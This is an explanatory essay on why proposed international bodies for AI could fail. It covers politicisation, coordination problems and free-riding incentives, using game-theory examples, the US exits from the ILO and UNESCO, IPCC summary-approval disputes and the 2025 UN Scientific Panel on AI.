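# How international organisations for AI could fail: politicisation, coordination and incentives

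## The bodies proposed for AI and three ways they can fail

An international organisation is a standing body that states set up, usually by treaty, with members, rules for making decisions and, in most cases, its own staff. Examples include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the World Health Organization (WHO). Governments, researchers and companies have proposed similar bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) to assess its risks, set standards, inspect developers or share warnings. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new institutions and traces the idea of a scientific panel to a 2018 French and Canadian plan. A few bodies now exist, including a UN scientific panel on AI.

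The argument for governing AI internationally is that AI products and the harm they do cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, argues that a state with good rules would still suffer from accidents and misuse that began elsewhere. It adds that the advantages of leading in AI may discourage states from regulating it at all, since opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness.

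International bodies in other fields have faced similar conditions for a century, and three kinds of failure recur among them. A body is politicised when its findings or decisions follow its members' alliances and interests instead of its mandate and the evidence. Coordination fails when states do not settle on a joint course, even though all of them would gain from it and each would keep to it if the others did. Incentives are misaligned when a member's own best choice differs from what the body needs it to do, even when all the others comply.

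### How an international organisation decides

The victors of the First World War created the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 to improve working conditions. It has the usual parts of an international organisation, which *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization* (Beigbeder, 1979) describes as they were in the late 1970s. All the member states met at a yearly conference, which adopted labour standards and, every second year, a budget. Each state sent two delegates for its government, one for its workers and one for its employers, and every delegate voted separately. Between conferences, a governing body of 56 people guided the work. Ten of its 28 government seats belonged to the states "of chief industrial importance". The governing body appointed a director-general, who appointed the secretariat, a permanent staff of 2,618 at the time.

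The members paid for this on a scale the conference approved. Of the 1977 budget of about $80 million, the United States owed 25% and the Soviet Union just under 13%, while Afghanistan and 55 other states owed $15,915 each. Voting power did not depend on contributions. The Western democracies together paid two-thirds of the budget but could no longer count on winning votes, because the membership had grown from 61 states in 1950 to 137 in 1978, mostly as newly independent countries joined.

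A majority rule of this kind lets an organisation act against the wishes of some members, who may then stop paying or leave. The main alternative is the consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no member objects, so every member has a veto. *International AI Institutions* leaves open which rule an AI body should have. Membership is voluntary under either rule. Most founding treaties let a state leave after giving notice, two years in the ILO's case, and no higher authority can force it to stay.

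### Four models for AI

Ho and colleagues sorted the tasks that an international body might take on into four models, each with precedents among existing organisations.

A Commission on Frontier AI ("frontier" meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would convene experts to report on what the technology can do and what dangers it carries. Its precedents are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the equivalent bodies for biodiversity and the ozone layer. The authors doubted whether there was yet enough science to assess. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers, but research on the risks of advanced AI was thin in 2023. They also expected politicisation. If governments nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, the commission would have no long-established discipline to shield it from their interests.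 Broad membership would make its reports more acceptable around the world but make it harder to agree on their content. They thought a smaller and less official panel might cope better with the pace of change. *International AI Institutions* adds an objection from Bak-Coleman and others that climate scientists have rich data, whereas researchers on digital technology often cannot get access to theirs.

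The second model, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would write safety standards, help states put them into law, and perhaps check that they had done so. Its precedents are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, and the IAEA. The checks could be light, with states reporting on themselves as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. FATF and ICAO go further and examine whether a country's rules match the international standard. The strictest checks would send inspectors into large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA sends them into nuclear plants. Ho and colleagues warned that states find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

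They saw three other difficulties for such an organisation. Setting standards is slow compared with the pace of AI development. The organisation would also have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to govern, at a time when models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. And states might not join, for fear that others would cheat undetected or that inspectors would steal their secrets. To encourage states to join, they considered giving members access to AI systems or computing power, and restricting imports of AI from countries without certification, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries that ICAO has not certified. Like-minded states might instead begin with a club, which gives its members benefits that outsiders do not get. A club can make decisions more easily, but may find it harder to enlist other countries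 later.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and open them to countries that could not build their own. Ho and colleagues compared it with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and with the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. They also compared it with two schemes for holding dangerous technology in common: the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority, which governments discussed after the Second World War but never set up. They were unsure that the collaborative would help much, because these countries lack infrastructure, training and local firms as well as access. It might also do harm, because people can misuse any general-purpose system powerful enough to be worth sharing. The collaborative would therefore have to spread the technology and contain it at the same time.

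The last of the four, an AI Safety Project, would give leading researchers computing power and access to models to work on making AI reliable. It would follow the example of the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion experiment ITER. But safety researchers may do their best work alongside the people who build frontier models, and an international project would draw them away from the companies where those people work. Companies may also refuse to open their models to outsiders who could copy them.

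The list includes politicisation by name. The reluctance of states to join and of companies to share is a vaguer problem, because it can have two causes that need different remedies.

### Telling coordination from incentives

In a coordination problem, a state would comply if it knew for certain that all the others would, whereas in an incentive problem it would not comply even then.

Two states, A and B, must each decide whether to adopt a common safety test for AI models or keep a national one. In each cell of the table, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets, with higher numbers being better. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

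| | B adopts the common test | B keeps its own |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the common test** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A keeps its own** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A state that changes over alone bears the expense and gains nothing. But if A is sure that B will adopt the common test, A does better by adopting it too (4 rather than 2), and the same is true for B. Once both have adopted it, neither wants to go back. However, it is also stable for both to keep their own tests. Each may wait for the other, and they can stay at 2 for years, even though their interests don't conflict, because they lack a meeting, a date or a credible announcement.

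Coordinating on a common test is harder when states prefer different tests. Suppose each of two states gets 4 if both use its own test, 3 if both use the other's, and 1 if they use different tests. Each would rather adopt the other's test than have the two differ, but each has a reason to insist on its own in the hope that the other will switch.

Now suppose the two states are each choosing whether to refrain from building some dangerous kind of model. A state that refrains loses 3, in business or military advantage, and its restraint adds safety worth 2 to each of the two states.

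| | B restrains itself | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 1 by doing the same and 2 by carrying on. If B carries on, A gets −1 by restraining itself and 0 by carrying on. Carrying on is better for A in both cases, and by the same reasoning for B, so they end at 0 each although both would prefer 1. This is a prisoners' dilemma. The state that gets 2 is free-riding, which means it benefits from the other's restraint without restraining itself. Announcing that it will comply doesn't help B, because if A is certain of B's restraint, A can expect 2 from carrying on and only 1 from complying, so only a change in the payoffs would help.

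The economist Scott Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, complained that scholars often confuse the two situations. He agreed that many international problems are matters of coordination, which states can solve without a higher authority. But he rejected the conclusion some had drawn from this, that cooperation in general is not much of a challenge, because protecting the ozone layer or the climate resembles the prisoners' dilemma. He also noted that a problem can combine the two. If a treaty's members penalise outsiders, the decision to join can become a matter of coordination even though the underlying problem is still one of incentives.

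Two states can refuse the same AI treaty for different reasons. One stays out only because it suspects its rivals of secret projects, and would comply if verification (checks by inspection, measurement or records) showed that they were complying. The other would keep building AI regardless of what its rivals did. Inspection alone gives it no reason to stop, so somebody must pay it or penalise it.

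A state's choice also depends heavily on how great it believes the danger is. If A believed that its own restraint spared it a loss of 4 instead of 2, it would be better off giving up 3 to restrain itself, whatever B did. Ho and colleagues similarly said that a governance organisation would struggle to get its standards adopted without global agreement on the risks. A scientific commission could help build that agreement, but probably not if its members had distorted its findings.

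### A self-enforcing agreement among ten states

With more than two states, the calculation changes, and a treaty can survive while achieving little. A self-enforcing agreement holds without a higher authority because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analysed treaties on shared natural resources in these terms. A similar but simpler case needs only ten identical states.

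When a state restrains itself, it loses 3.5 and every state, itself included, gains 1. A state that restrains itself alone therefore gets 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, so it will not do it. If all ten restrain themselves, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, or 65 in total. In general, when *k* states restrain themselves, each of them gets *k* − 3.5 and each of the others gets *k*. Suppose the members of an agreement decide together, and restrain themselves only if that leaves them better off than doing nothing.

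| Members | Do they act? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No (they would get −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | Yes | 6.5 | – | 65 |

When all ten states are members, a state that leaves saves 3.5 and loses only the 1 that its own restraint gave it, because the other nine still find it worthwhile to continue. Its payoff rises from 6.5 to 9. The same holds for each smaller membership down to five, where leaving raises a state's payoff from 1.5 to 4. In each case, the state that leaves gains 2.5.

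With four members, a member no longer gains by leaving. If one left, the remaining three would get −0.5 each by continuing, so they would give up, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. No outsider joins either, because it already gets 4 and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member. Four is therefore the only size at which a group both acts and keeps its members. The four members get 0.5 each and the six outsiders get 4 each, for a total of 26 out of a possible 65.

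The stable group is larger when restraint costs more, but there is then less to gain from cooperating. At a cost of 1.5 the ten states could gain 85 between them, but only two would stay in an agreement, and the total gain would be 17. At a cost of 9.5 all ten would stay, because the agreement would collapse if any one of them left, but together they would gain only 5. Barrett drew the same lesson from his more elaborate models, that cooperation is often hardest where it would do most good. With a hundred states and a cost of 3.5 again, the stable group still has four members, and it secures 4% of the possible gain. Barrett's 1994 article likewise found that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

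The example leaves out that real states differ in size, interact repeatedly, and can reward or punish one another. Repetition looks the most promising of these, since in theory patient states can sustain full cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. Barrett objected that the theory assumes the parties cannot renegotiate, although real governments do so all the time. After one state cheats, the others may do better by striking a new bargain than by carrying out a threat that also hurts them, and a state considering cheating can foresee this. Full cooperation among three or more states may then be impossible.

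A treaty can have many signatories and still not prevent free-riding. States can negotiate by consensus, weaken the obligations until everyone is willing to sign, and then comply almost perfectly. Barrett described free-riding in such a treaty as every member doing too little.

### Politicisation as a failure and as an accusation

Politicisation has no payoff table, and it is harder to identify because states also accuse an organisation of it when they want to leave, or want others to believe that they might.

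In November 1975 the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, gave the ILO the required two years' notice of withdrawal. In June 1974 the organisation's conference had condemned Israel for racial discrimination and violations of trade union rights, by 224 votes to none with 122 abstentions, although no expert body had examined the allegations. A year later it admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer, and the Israeli and American delegations walked out. Beigbeder summarises four complaints in Kissinger's letter: governments controlled many of the delegates who were supposed to represent workers and employers, the ILO cared about human rights selectively, it condemned states without due process, and it suffered from "increasing and excessive politicization". The notice was partly a bargaining move. Kissinger wrote that the United States did not want to leave but was prepared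 to, and President Carter later repeated the passage as his own policy in *International Labor Organization Statement by the President*.

In 1977 a proposal to screen out resolutions that bypassed the ILO's procedures won 134 votes to 2 but failed for lack of a quorum, because 219 delegates abstained. Delegates used the same tactic to block a report by the conference's committee on breaches of labour standards, which had named the Soviet Union among others and set aside Arab accusations against Israel. The United States left the ILO that November.

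Part of the American case is sound, since condemning a state without an inquiry, or rejecting a report because of whom it names, is politicisation in the strict sense. But the case is less convincing as an explanation of the departure. In 1976 the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, refused to consider a report by its own medical experts on the territories that Israel occupied. The official reason was procedural, but according to other accounts the Assembly objected because the report recorded improvements. This was at least as clear a case of politicisation, yet the United States stayed in the WHO and warmly reaffirmed its support two years later. It had also tolerated government-controlled workers' delegates for decades before the departure.

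The ILO stood out for its enemies in Washington. Beigbeder, citing press reports, named the trade union federation AFL-CIO under George Meany, the Chamber of Commerce and the pro-Israeli lobby, whose goodwill Carter needed for an energy bill and the Panama Canal treaties. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), Kissinger privately tells the UN Secretary-General that Meany is "up in arms" and that labour will go to Congress if the government gives no notice. The CIA's *Politicization of International Technical Organizations* (August 1975) found that "politicization" had become the standard word for almost any difficulty the United States met in international bodies. The analysts judged that there was a great deal of political rhetoric in the technical organisations but only minor damage to their work.

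When the United States left, the ILO lost a quarter of its planned budget for 1978 and 1979, or $42.3 million, and 110 staff posts. Thirty states covered a small part of the lost funding. In June 1978 a new resolution against Israel failed for lack of a quorum. Beigbeder thought the American exit had played a role in the vote, but he found no reform of the ILO's constitution and no visible effect on other UN bodies. The United States returned in 1980.

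The United States gave notice to UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, at the end of 1983. Time's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO* quotes a senior official as saying that UNESCO had "extraneously politicized virtually every subject it deals with". There were real disputes behind this charge. UNESCO had excluded Israel from a regional group in 1974 and readmitted it two years later, and in 1980 a majority of its members had called for a "new world information order", with licences for journalists and more government control over the media. UNESCO had retreated from that under Western pressure, though it still put $16 million into studying media reform. But American Theatre's *U.S. Exits UNESCO* (1985) quotes Representative Jim Leach, the leading opponent of withdrawal in Congress, as saying that the United States had "prevailed on every major issue" there in recent years.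 The United States still left, and stayed out until 2003.

Maertens and Louis (2021), in *Why International Organizations Hate Politics*, argue that international organisations make it easy to accuse them of politicisation. Their staff insist that they do technical work and keep out of politics, but no body that divides costs and sets rules among states can really do that. Any sign of political argument then looks like a betrayal of the mandate and gives a member that dislikes the results a respectable reason to leave. Maertens and Louis add that this pose of neutrality hides the choices an organisation makes and leaves less room to dispute them.

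Other scholars take a more favourable view of politics in international bodies. Zürn, Binder and Ecker-Ehrhardt hold that international institutions become politicised because they have gained authority, which would make public quarrels over them a sign of importance as much as of decay. In this wider sense, politicisation means that more people contest what an institution does and try to use it. Some who study it think that open dispute can make a body more legitimate by bringing in groups that experts and diplomats used to leave out, though they concede that the groups best able to take part come mostly from rich countries.

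Politicisation, in the narrow sense, can still be treated as a failure. An assembly exists so that governments can argue openly about political questions, such as how much risk from AI to accept and who should pay for reducing it. But whether a given model can help someone make a weapon is a question of evidence, and a body fails at its task if its answer depends on which member built the model.

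## Climate science: a panel whose summaries governments approve line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research on climate change and reports to governments, but does no research of its own. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming, and mitigation (limiting emissions). They completed six assessments between 1990 and 2023. Any UN member can take part, and decisions need a consensus, even on the wording of the summaries that ministers and journalists read. Many proposals for a scientific body on AI start from this model.

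### From outline to approved summary

IPCC (2013) sets out the procedure in an appendix to its governing principles. A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, meeting as the full panel, then decide whether to produce the report and settle its outline, schedule and budget. According to *Politics of approval*, a book chapter on the procedure, some governments use this stage to limit what the scientists will later write about.

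Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, but the Bureau, a committee of climate experts whom the governments elect for each assessment, chooses among the nominees. For the sixth assessment it chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees, according to *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026).

The authors write a first draft from published research, and other experts comment on it. A second draft goes to governments as well as experts. The authors must take the comments into account but need not accept them, and the panel publishes the comments and replies once the report is finished. Governments then send final written comments on the summary before they meet to approve it. At that point, they can change some parts of the report more than others.

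| Part of the report | What governments do | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters and technical summary | Accept them as a whole, without discussing the lines | In practice very little |
| Longer part of the synthesis report, which combines the three working groups' findings | Adopt it section by section | Passages that do not fit the summary or the underlying reports, which the authors then rewrite |
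| Summary for policymakers | Approve it line by line | Any wording, as long as the result agrees with the chapters |

The scientists' main protection is the requirement that the summary and chapters agree, and some of the authors attend the session to enforce it. But after governments have approved a summary, the authors may also edit the chapters to match it, provided they list the changes in writing. More importantly, the requirement does not prevent deletions, because a summary that omits a finding does not contradict the chapter that contains it.

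### The Berlin session of 2014

In April 2014 delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the fifth assessment's mitigation report. The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed the emissions of each. Pidcock (2014) explains in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* that the data showed emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off in the previous decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries, such as China, had grown rapidly. Governments were due to negotiate a new climate agreement in Paris the following year, and one of the hardest questions was how to divide the burden of cutting emissions.

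The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes the quarrel in detail. The panel's authors argued that income explained a country's emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. A number of developing countries replied that a World Bank classification had no place in climate policy, that sorting countries by income at one moment biased the results, and that income did not "capture history". Some proposed dividing the world into developed and developing countries instead. The authors objected that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low. After three days the authors offered to keep nearly the same groups but remove the word "income" everywhere except in one footnote, and several countries refused that too.

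On the Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, told the delegates that there was no consensus. They deleted four figures, three that used the income groups and one that showed emissions by region. They could not agree on new wording for the accompanying text either, so they also deleted two paragraphs and part of a third. The United States, Norway, France and others wanted at least to keep two references to the relevant chapters, but Saudi Arabia opposed this and the references were deleted too. On the last day Germany tried and failed to restore a sentence from an earlier draft, which stated that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry.

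Other objections at the same session did less damage. The draft attributed 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 to fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia, supported by Venezuela, Qatar, Iraq and others, asked for a longer period and for the removal of the words "fossil fuels". The approved sentence attributes about 78% of the increase from 1970 to 2010 to fossil fuels and industrial processes, and adds that the share was similar in the last decade. Several developing countries also wanted to delete the finding that scenarios for limiting warming to 2°C involve emission cuts of 40 to 70% by 2050. The approved summary keeps the finding and adds figures for less ambitious scenarios. In both cases delegates could compromise by adding text, but they could not do this for the income groups, because the dispute was over whether to include them in the summary at all.

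There had been a similar fight seven months earlier over the carbon budget, the idea that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time. According to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it, and it was the last part of the physical science summary that governments approved. The scientists who drafted the summary had learned from review comments that some governments disliked the idea, and had prepared for the resistance.

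Within days of the Berlin session, Robert Stavins, a Harvard professor and one of the report's coordinating lead authors, complained that governments had treated as unacceptable any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions. In July *Science* published three articles by other report authors, who disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had reviewed for years and considered robust. Edenhofer and Jan Minx maintained that the summary was still scientifically credible. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer said the real difficulty was the "entanglements of facts and values". In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) argued that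 complaints of government overreach were too simplistic, and they opposed insulating scientists further.

The deletions were politicisation in the strict sense. The emissions data stayed in the chapters unchanged, and the objectors themselves called the issue highly political because negotiators would use the summary. But they also had a reasonable point. A chart by income draws attention to who is adding emissions now, whereas a chart of emissions since the industrial revolution would draw attention to who caused most of the problem. Both can be accurate, and scientific evidence alone cannot determine which belongs in a summary of a few dozen pages.

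### Measuring governments' influence

Crippa and Bayer looked for such influence across a whole text, the summary of the 2022 mitigation report. They took all 4,954 comments that governments had sent on the draft and compared the versions before and after. On average, the report's authors changed the text in response to 31% of comments, and 8% led to a deletion. The United States sent the most comments, and 37% of them led to changes.

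They then tested whether a country's comment was more likely to change the summary when the authors handling it worked in that country. They identified these authors from the chapters cited in each passage, compared comments on the same passage, and allowed for each country's general rate of success. The predicted chance of a change was 43% when none of the authors was an academic from the commenting country, and 63% when about a third were. Authors from that country who worked outside universities and research institutes, including in government ministries, had no clear effect. Crippa and Bayer therefore doubt that governments put pressure on authors directly. They suggest that academics have their own reasons to please a government that influences appointments and research funding.

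The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. In a survey experiment, Crippa and Bayer asked 167 IPCC authors to judge invented comments that had been randomly assigned a nationality. Academics did not favour their own governments, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Changes made in response to comments are also not always distortions. One American comment asked why solar and wind power with equal capacity had different market shares, and the IPCC authors rewrote a caption to explain the difference. The study covers only written comments, which authors can reject, and not the approval session, where any government can block a sentence.

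Evidence is mixed on whether the summaries understate or overstate the science. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the summary of the 2023 synthesis report. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* reports a preliminary study by Galiani and colleagues, which found that the summaries made more extreme claims than the chapters. Both can be true, because scientists draft the summaries and may overstate one result before governments tone down another.

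### A deadlock over dates and an American exit

Since the sixth assessment, governments have also disagreed about when the next one should appear. Under the Paris Agreement, states periodically review their collective progress in a "global stocktake", and the second ends in 2028. At a session in Hangzhou in February 2025, most governments backed a plan to finish the three main reports by August 2028 so that the stocktake could use them. According to Climate Home, the supporters included European countries, Japan, small island states and most of the least developed countries. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed the plan.

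The opponents argue that developing countries need more time to review and approve the reports. They also argue that a 2028 deadline would leave the authors less than three years, because the Bureau chose them only in August 2025, and that fitting the reports to the stocktake would itself politicise the science (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

Governments met in Addis Ababa in October 2026 and failed, for the sixth session in a row, to agree on a timetable for the panel's reports, although they reduced the options to four. All four would deliver the physical science report in April or May 2028. The remaining dispute is over the reports on impacts and mitigation, which would follow between July 2028 and July 2029. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session, and it resumed online in December. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027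 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), delegates put off the timetable again but agreed on money for 2027 so that work could continue. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) of 7 December reports that the agreement covers only part of a budget.

The consensus rule favours whichever side gains from delay, which makes this dispute more lopsided than a coordination problem in which states prefer different dates but would all rather have some date than none. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff, the October meeting was probably the last at which governments could have timed the reports to match the stocktake. A government that wanted the reports to come later only had to withhold its consent, and each failed session brought it closer to the result it preferred.

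The United States took little part in this dispute. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* reports that it had pulled out of the Hangzhou meeting a few days before the meeting began. In January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The panel has no founding treaty for a state to renounce, and its rules treat every UN member as a member of the panel. Leaving therefore means the United States stops attending and paying, and a later president could presumably reverse the decision by sending a delegation.

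### The case for letting governments approve

Defenders of the procedure point out that it leaves the full report to the scientists. Everything delegates removed in Berlin remained in the chapters and the technical summary, as even Victor stressed. Edenhofer said the authors' presence had kept the summary consistent with the science.

The other argument is that approval commits governments. Dubash and colleagues wrote that it gives governments some ownership of the summary, which they do not have of the chapters, and that this distinguishes the IPCC's reports from many other technical reports. According to Geden (2025), the same governments usually do not question the approved text when they later negotiate climate treaties. Negotiators can then debate what to do without first having to agree on whether the planet is warming.

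But this commitment has limits. The United States sent more comments on the 2022 summary than any other government, and more than a third of them were accepted. Less than four years later, under another president, it left the panel. Victor also doubted that any reform would let a body that needs consensus deal well with politically difficult subjects. In National Geographic (2014), he advised the public to look to individual governments and their national assessments on those subjects.

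### An IPCC for AI

Ho and colleagues propose a Commission on Frontier AI that would follow the IPCC's example. They want a clear buffer between the experts who assess the evidence and the policymakers who represent their states, and they want the commission to inform policy without prescribing it, as the IPCC tries to do. In a footnote, however, they allow that the commission might adopt line-by-line approval if legitimacy mattered most. That would make the buffer hard to keep, because the experts' almost only protection from governments in an approval session is the rule that the summary must match the chapters.

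An international AI panel would most resemble the IPCC in the reasons governments would have to interfere. Only a few countries have companies that build frontier models, so a finding that certain models are dangerous would in effect be a finding about those countries. Their governments would have the same motive to remove a table of risks by developer as some governments had to remove emissions by income group. Tasks such as testing models also require experts on frontier systems, many of whom work in the same few countries. If the pattern Crippa and Bayer found holds elsewhere, those countries would get more of their comments accepted without asking for special treatment.

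The comparison with climate is weaker on the science itself, because AI has no discipline as long established as climate science. Ho and colleagues suggested that a commission hold workshops and publish research agendas to help build one. In Berlin, delegates could cut a figure from the summary, but the data behind it remained in the chapters and in published studies that anyone could consult. Much of the evidence about AI models belongs to the companies that make them. If a commission obtained such evidence in confidence and governments then removed it from the summary, the public might not find it anywhere else.

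The pace of AI is another difficulty. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes, whereas the UN's AI panel has to report every year. An AI body on the IPCC's timetable that settled its outline in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, would have published its findings in 2025 or 2026. There is a limit to how much the cycle could be shortened. Under the IPCC's rules, the two main rounds of review normally take at least fourteen weeks in total, and the final comments on the summary and the approval session come after that. An AI panel could save some of that time by skipping government approval, but a government that disliked its findings could then truthfully say that it had never agreed to them.

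## The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, set up two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report and may add shorter "thematic briefs". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners hear the panel's report and discuss AI policy. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make rules.

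States agreed in principle to create the panel and the dialogue in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica and Spain then led months of talks on the details. The UN General Assembly set the terms for both bodies in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. Governments do not approve what the panel writes, so it avoids the line-by-line approval sessions that have caused the IPCC so much trouble. But governments still appoint the panel's members and can reconsider its future in 2027.

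### What governments disputed in 2025

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, gave the Council on Foreign Relations an account of the talks. The developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Rich countries opposed any channel that might let governments influence the science. But almost everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, which fund much AI research.

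An early draft gave governments much of what the developing countries wanted, but little of it survived. CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks, summarises the version of 15 May 2025 in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

| | Draft of May 2025 | Resolution of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | A committee of 20, half nominated by states and half appointed by the UN Secretary-General | The Secretary-General recommends a list of 40, and the General Assembly appoints them |
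| Link to governments | A "Plenary on AI", meeting twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input | The panel's co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views |
| Secretariat | Three UN bodies, named in the text | Support from across the UN system, with no single office in charge |
| Joint statement by governments | A declaration on AI governance | "Common understandings" on priorities, as an input to a review in 2027 |

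By 4 June the draft no longer included the plenary or the committee, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The same revision added a requirement that the panel's reports be "non-prescriptive". Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records further safeguards from later that month, including a ban on UN employees as members and a firmer duty to disclose conflicts of interest. Those who wanted a role for governments won a small concession at the end. The fourth draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, in July, still did not mention nominations by states, but the final text requires the Secretary-General to give them "due consideration".

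Governments also disagreed about whether the dialogue should lead to a text of their own. The late June draft included plans for a separate resolution on AI governance, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* calls a contentious point in the talks. By July the proposed resolution had become a declaration, and by August only "common understandings", which the chairs of the second dialogue are to seek through consultations.

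The dispute over the secretariat had more to do with distrust of the UN's agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations. The May draft named the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Member states were unwilling to put the digital office in charge, Oweke writes, and the June revision removed all three names. The resolution left the arrangement to the Secretary-General, who brought all three back. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, the digital office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO.

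The resolution's largest gap is in the panel's rules of procedure. Governments did not specify how the experts should draft a report, settle disagreements or handle a conflict of interest once a member has disclosed it, or who should write these rules. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states writes them. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on fuller principles and settled for vague wording out of political expediency. Like the two states with rival safety tests, they all preferred some common result to none, and they could set up a panel quickly by leaving out whatever they disagreed about.

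Governments did not give the panel a budget. The Secretary-General has to support it "within existing resources", and the resolution encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily. The panel therefore has to look for money, some of which might come from the technology industry, even though governments had worked to keep it independent of that industry.

### Choosing the members

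The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries between 25 September and 31 October 2025. Anyone qualified could apply, with or without a government's support. In his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, António Guterres said that ITU, UNESCO and the digital office had reviewed the candidates. These three bodies also provide the secretariat, so they helped to select the people they serve. Guterres then recommended 40 names. The criteria were expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary outlook, and a balance of regions and of men and women, with places for experts from countries at different levels of technological development.

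About one applicant in 65 succeeded. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. No nationality may have more than two seats, so at most three countries have a second member, and no country can fill a large share of the author teams. This limits the home advantage that Crippa and Bayer found at the IPCC. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist well known for warning about the dangers of AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

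The limit of two also applies to employers, but it does not exclude the AI industry. Four of the 40 have their main job at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at Microsoft. Including them is easy to justify, because many of the people who understand the most capable systems work for the companies that build them. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but the UN was the only employer whose staff were ineligible.

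### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly had to accept or reject the list of 40 experts as a whole. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. The UN's summary of the meeting gives the delegates' reasons.

The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition" in this century. Yet in August 2025 the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus, when it could have demanded a vote. Another UN summary records that the United States did demand a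 vote at that meeting on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, and cast the only vote against it.

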